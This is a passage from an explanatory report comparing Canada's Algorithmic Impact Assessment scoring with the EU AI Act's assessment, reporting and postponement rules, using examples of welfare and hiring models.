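| Approval to operate | None | None | Head of the department | Treasury Board |

At Level II and above, the department must also have qualified experts review the system (at least one at Level II and two at Level IV) and must publish the review or a summary. It can instead publish the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal.

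Suppose a department plans to screen benefit applications with a model, and the department's answers add up to 95 risk points. That is 56% of 169, so the system is at Level III. If the department has 61 mitigation points (79%), the score stays the same. With 62 points (81%), the score falls to 95 × 0.85 = 80.75, or 48%, and the system drops to Level II. With that one extra point, a person no longer has to make the final decision on each application, and the head of the department no longer has to approve the system.

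The deduction also does not depend on which risks the safeguards address. A Canadian department can miss any 15 of the 77 mitigation points and still receive the full deduction, so it could qualify without consulting anyone, although other rules might require it to consult. Consultation was how Amsterdam learned that welfare recipients objected to the whole idea of scoring applicants.

Another weakness, which especially affects the early round, is that the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they do not know an answer. This is cautious for questions about mitigation, because the department gets no credit for a safeguard it has not planned, but it means that an unknown risk is scored as if it were low. If the benefits model's developers do not yet know the answers that will later add 20 points, their first assessment will give 75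 points, or 44%, and suggest Level II. About a third of all risk points concern data, which the developers may not have chosen when design begins. The second round can correct the level, but by then the department may have built a system that makes decisions without a person.

### Forecasts and evidence in a published assessment

The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* give 30 risk points and 29 mitigation points to a model that helps manage the workload of Employment Insurance, the federal scheme for people who lose their jobs. This put the model at Level I. The mitigation score was too low to reduce the risk score. The department used an earlier version of the questionnaire, so the 30 points cannot be compared with today's maximum.

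Some answers on the form describe things that an outsider with access could check. An auditor could confirm from the code that the software sorts large sets of data, and from case records that officers recalculate a claim if the client asks about the file. Other answers are forecasts or hopes. To show that giving priority to active claims allows efficient use of resources, as the form claims, the department would have to compare its work before and after the change. According to the form, a branch of the department also reviews certain issues to ensure accuracy and fairness. An auditor could check that these reviews take place, but whether they make the results fair depends on error rates for different groups of claimants.

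The score combines answers of both kinds, and the total determines the duties. At Level I, the department does not have to tell claimants that it uses the model or ask experts to review it. But the recalculation helps only people who contact the department, and claimants who do not know about the model have less reason to do that.

### How departments have used the assessment

Kaye (2024), in *How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved*, reports that the agencies using the process include the national police and those for employment, transport and veterans. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes an immigration and refugee lawyer who reads the published forms to understand how algorithms influence decisions about his clients. The forms are useful to him even if they never changed a system's design.

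The government's reviews point to problems with timing and quality. *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review*, by Bitar, Hall and Deshaies, lists the timing of publication among the directive's challenges. The Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* then made publication before launch a requirement in 2023. According to GCWiki's *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision Making*, the Treasury Board also wrote a guide to improve the consistency and quality of answers, which suggests that departments had been answering carelessly or inconsistently.

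The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Overview 4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* proposed that senior officials approve each assessment and that the government publish an annual summary of compliance. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* reports that the June 2025 amendment strengthened testing, monitoring and senior officials' accountability. Requiring a named official's approval makes it harder to treat the form as a minor task for junior staff, but that official still works for the department that wants the system.

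The published assessments are also not a full list of the government's AI. For the first version of a federal AI register, officials had to draw on access-to-information requests and answers to questions in Parliament as well. This does not prove that departments broke the rules, because the directive covers only AI that plays a part in decisions about people.

### The sequence of assessments in the EU's AI Act

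The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires assessment at several stages and divides it between the provider and the deployer. Its strictest duties apply to high-risk systems. These include AI for uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, credit scoring and deciding who gets welfare, and AI that serves a safety function in regulated products such as medical devices.

| Assessment | Who does it | What they can see | Who receives the result |
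|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management, throughout the system's life | Provider | The whole system and its development records | Provider; authorities can ask for the documentation |
| Conformity assessment, before sale or first use | Provider for most listed uses; an independent body for some biometric systems and many products | Provider: everything. Independent body: documents and datasets, and the model itself if necessary | Provider signs a declaration and keeps it for the authorities |
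| Fundamental rights impact assessment, before first use | Public bodies and some private deployers | The provider's instructions and the deployer's own plans | National market surveillance authority |
| Monitoring after sale | Provider | Data from deployers and other sources | Provider; authorities can ask for the documentation |
| Incident reporting | Provider, often alerted by a deployer | Evidence about the incident | National market surveillance authority or the EU's AI Office |

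Suppose a company sells a city a welfare screening model similar to Amsterdam's. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, lists the company's duties. During development, the company must identify and reduce known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse. It must also test the system against measures and thresholds that it set beforehand. The company chooses the thresholds itself, but choosing them first makes it harder to lower the standard after a bad result.

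In the conformity assessment, the company checks whether the system meets the Act's requirements, such as those on data quality, accuracy and human oversight. For a welfare model, the company does this without an outside assessor, by examining its own technical documentation and confirming that the development process followed it. Under *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, a system is presumed to comply if the company follows official European standards. Any later substantial modification requires a new assessment.

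When an independent body does take part, it has more access than most of the outside auditors in earlier cases. It can examine the training and test data and, if it is not satisfied with the company's tests, run its own. It can demand white-box access, meaning access to the trained model and its parameters, only after other reasonable means have proved insufficient.

A provider whose system has a listed use can also conclude that the system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm. The provider must document this judgement before sale and register the system. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, kept the registration but shortened it, so the public entry no longer has to summarise the provider's reasons. Authorities can still request the full reasoning. Outsiders will find a provider's decision hard to challenge, as they do when a New York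 employer decides that its tool needs no audit.

### The deployer's assessment before first use

AI Act Service Desk's *Article 27*, the official text, requires the city to assess the model's effects on fundamental rights before first using it. The city describes how and how often it will use the system, who is likely to be affected, what harm they might suffer, who will oversee the system, and what will happen if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. It then sends a completed template to the market surveillance authority, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27* explains. The city can start using the system without the authority's approval of the assessment, but must update the assessment if circumstances change.

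This duty covers public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. It leaves out most private employers. A company in Paris that buys software to screen job applicants will have to follow the rules for deployers, but it will not have to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment, even though hiring is a high-risk use.

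The Act also does not require the city to test the model on its own residents for this assessment. In similar cases, the city may rely on an earlier assessment, including one by the provider. That saves work, but a provider's assessment may not reflect local conditions. For example, Epic's updated sepsis model needed very different alert thresholds at different health systems.

### What passes between provider and deployer

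Most of what the city knows about the model will come from the instructions for use. These must state the system's purpose, its accuracy, the known circumstances in which it could cause harm, and how people should oversee it. They must give its performance for particular groups only "when appropriate", so the city might receive an overall error rate with no separate figures for migrants or parents. The technical documentation, which describes the training data and design choices in detail, goes to authorities and independent bodies on request, but the Act gives an ordinary deployer no general right to it.

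The Act requires the original provider to share much more information when a deployer becomes a provider. Under the rule reproduced in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, this happens if, for example, a deployer substantially modifies a high-risk system or adapts another system to a high-risk use. Since the 2026 amendment, the original provider has had to give the new one sufficient technical documentation, tell it about the system's known limitations and failures, and allow targeted access for testing. The original provider can avoid these duties by clearly stating that nobody may turn its product into a high-risk system. A city that buys a finished welfare model and uses it as intended would benefit just as much from a list of known failures, but it has to rely on the instructions or negotiate for more in its contract.

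*Article 26*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, also requires deployers to monitor the system, keep its logs and tell the provider about risks and serious incidents. The provider must collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life. It can detect patterns across many customers that no single customer could, provided that customers record the right facts and share them. In the Workday lawsuit, the data the plaintiffs obtained did not include applicants' ages.

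Serious incidents include deaths, serious damage to health and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. The provider normally has to report one within 15 days of learning of it, or within 10 days if someone has died. Discrimination by a screening model may be harder to recognise than a death, because each wrongful flag can look like an ordinary mistake. Amsterdam discovered its model's bias only by comparing error rates for whole groups of applicants. A provider that never makes such a comparison could remain unaware of the discrimination and so meet the reporting deadline without ever reporting it.

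Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as national equality bodies, can help fill this gap. Under the amended Act, they can ask a market surveillance authority for the documentation it holds or can obtain, and the authority must respond without undue delay. But these bodies first need a reason to suspect a particular system.

### What the 2026 postponement changed

The EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems because the technical standards were late and many countries had not set up the authorities to enforce them. Without standards, each provider assessing its own system would have had to decide what counted as good enough. The postponement gives companies time to prepare, but it also delays the new protections by 16 months for the listed uses and by a year for AI in regulated products.

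| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | Bans on certain uses of AI |
| August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models, including the summaries of training content |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on systems that generate intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for listed uses, including the deployer's fundamental rights assessment |
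| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The postponement also covers the deployer's assessment, because it is in the same part of the Act as the other duties of providers and deployers. A city can therefore start using a welfare model in December 2026 without this assessment. The postponement does not mention the parts of the Act that contain the articles on conformity assessment, monitoring and incident reporting. But these articles concern high-risk systems, and the rules that define such systems are postponed, so the articles appear to have no practical effect yet.

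EU data-protection law still requires an impact assessment when the processing of personal data is likely to put people's rights at high risk, which a welfare model could well do. The 2026 amendment also allows deployers, under strict conditions, to use sensitive data such as ethnicity to look for bias. This removes one obstacle to the kind of testing Amsterdam did, but does not require anyone to test.

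The high-risk duties will apply to systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly after the relevant date. A system counts as already on the market if the provider first sold that type and model before that date. If a company sells its first copy of a hiring tool in November 2027, neither the company nor employers who buy the same tool in 2029 will owe the new duties while its design stays the same. Likewise, a bank with an older credit-scoring system may never have to assess the system's effects on fundamental rights.

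This gives providers a reason to launch before the deadline and to avoid major changes afterwards, even changes that would make a system fairer. It also ties risk to design changes, although a model with an unchanged design can become less accurate when the people it is used on change. How the rule affects software updated every few weeks will depend largely on which updates count as significant.

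Systems intended for public authorities lose this exemption in August 2030. A city that starts using a welfare model in 2027 might then assess the model's effects on fundamental rights after three years of use. The assessment could draw on real complaints and error rates, which are not available before first use. However, the city would have organised its work around the model by then and would find it harder to give up.

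### Paperwork or an early decision

Critics argue that early questionnaires turn into paperwork, because people who want a project to go ahead will find answers that let it. The Canadian scoring rules leave some room for this, such as the all-or-nothing deduction and the low score for unknown answers. The EU's 2026 amendment leaves more, because deployers can now copy relevant parts of a data-protection assessment into the fundamental rights assessment. This avoids duplicate work but may tempt them to resubmit the privacy assessment under a new title. Neither set of rules has a score or finding that automatically stops a project, though the EU bans some uses outright.

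Amsterdam's experience partly supports the critics. The city's data-protection advisers and Deloitte approved Smart Check, but the city later abandoned it. However, the welfare recipients consulted early on had clearly recommended stopping. The city could have acted on their recommendation before the shadow run and the pilot, but they had no power to block the project.

The case for early assessment is that it can raise questions while developers can still easily act on the answers. The skin-lesion project is the best evidence for this, since its engineers redefined their aim after the workshops. But those workshops brought in 35 experts who could question the engineers, which is very different from a department filling in a form about itself. The Dutch pilot that combined Z-Inspection with a fundamental rights assessment does not show that the assessment changed a decision about money. *Assessing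 Fundamental Rights Risks in High-Risk AI Systems* (Riehle, 2026) summarises a report by the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights that is based on interviews with developers, vendors and users. Interviews can reveal how people understand the new duties, but not whether an assessment would lead them to cancel a project.

The timing of the duties also weakens the argument about money. Canada's questionnaire comes early enough to influence a budget, but Level III and IV systems need formal approval only just before production, when the department has paid for most of the work. In the EU, a city must assess a system before first using it, but by then it may have signed a contract with the provider. A city that wants to be free to reject a system would have to begin the assessment while it is still comparing bids, and make error rates for different groups a condition of the purchase.
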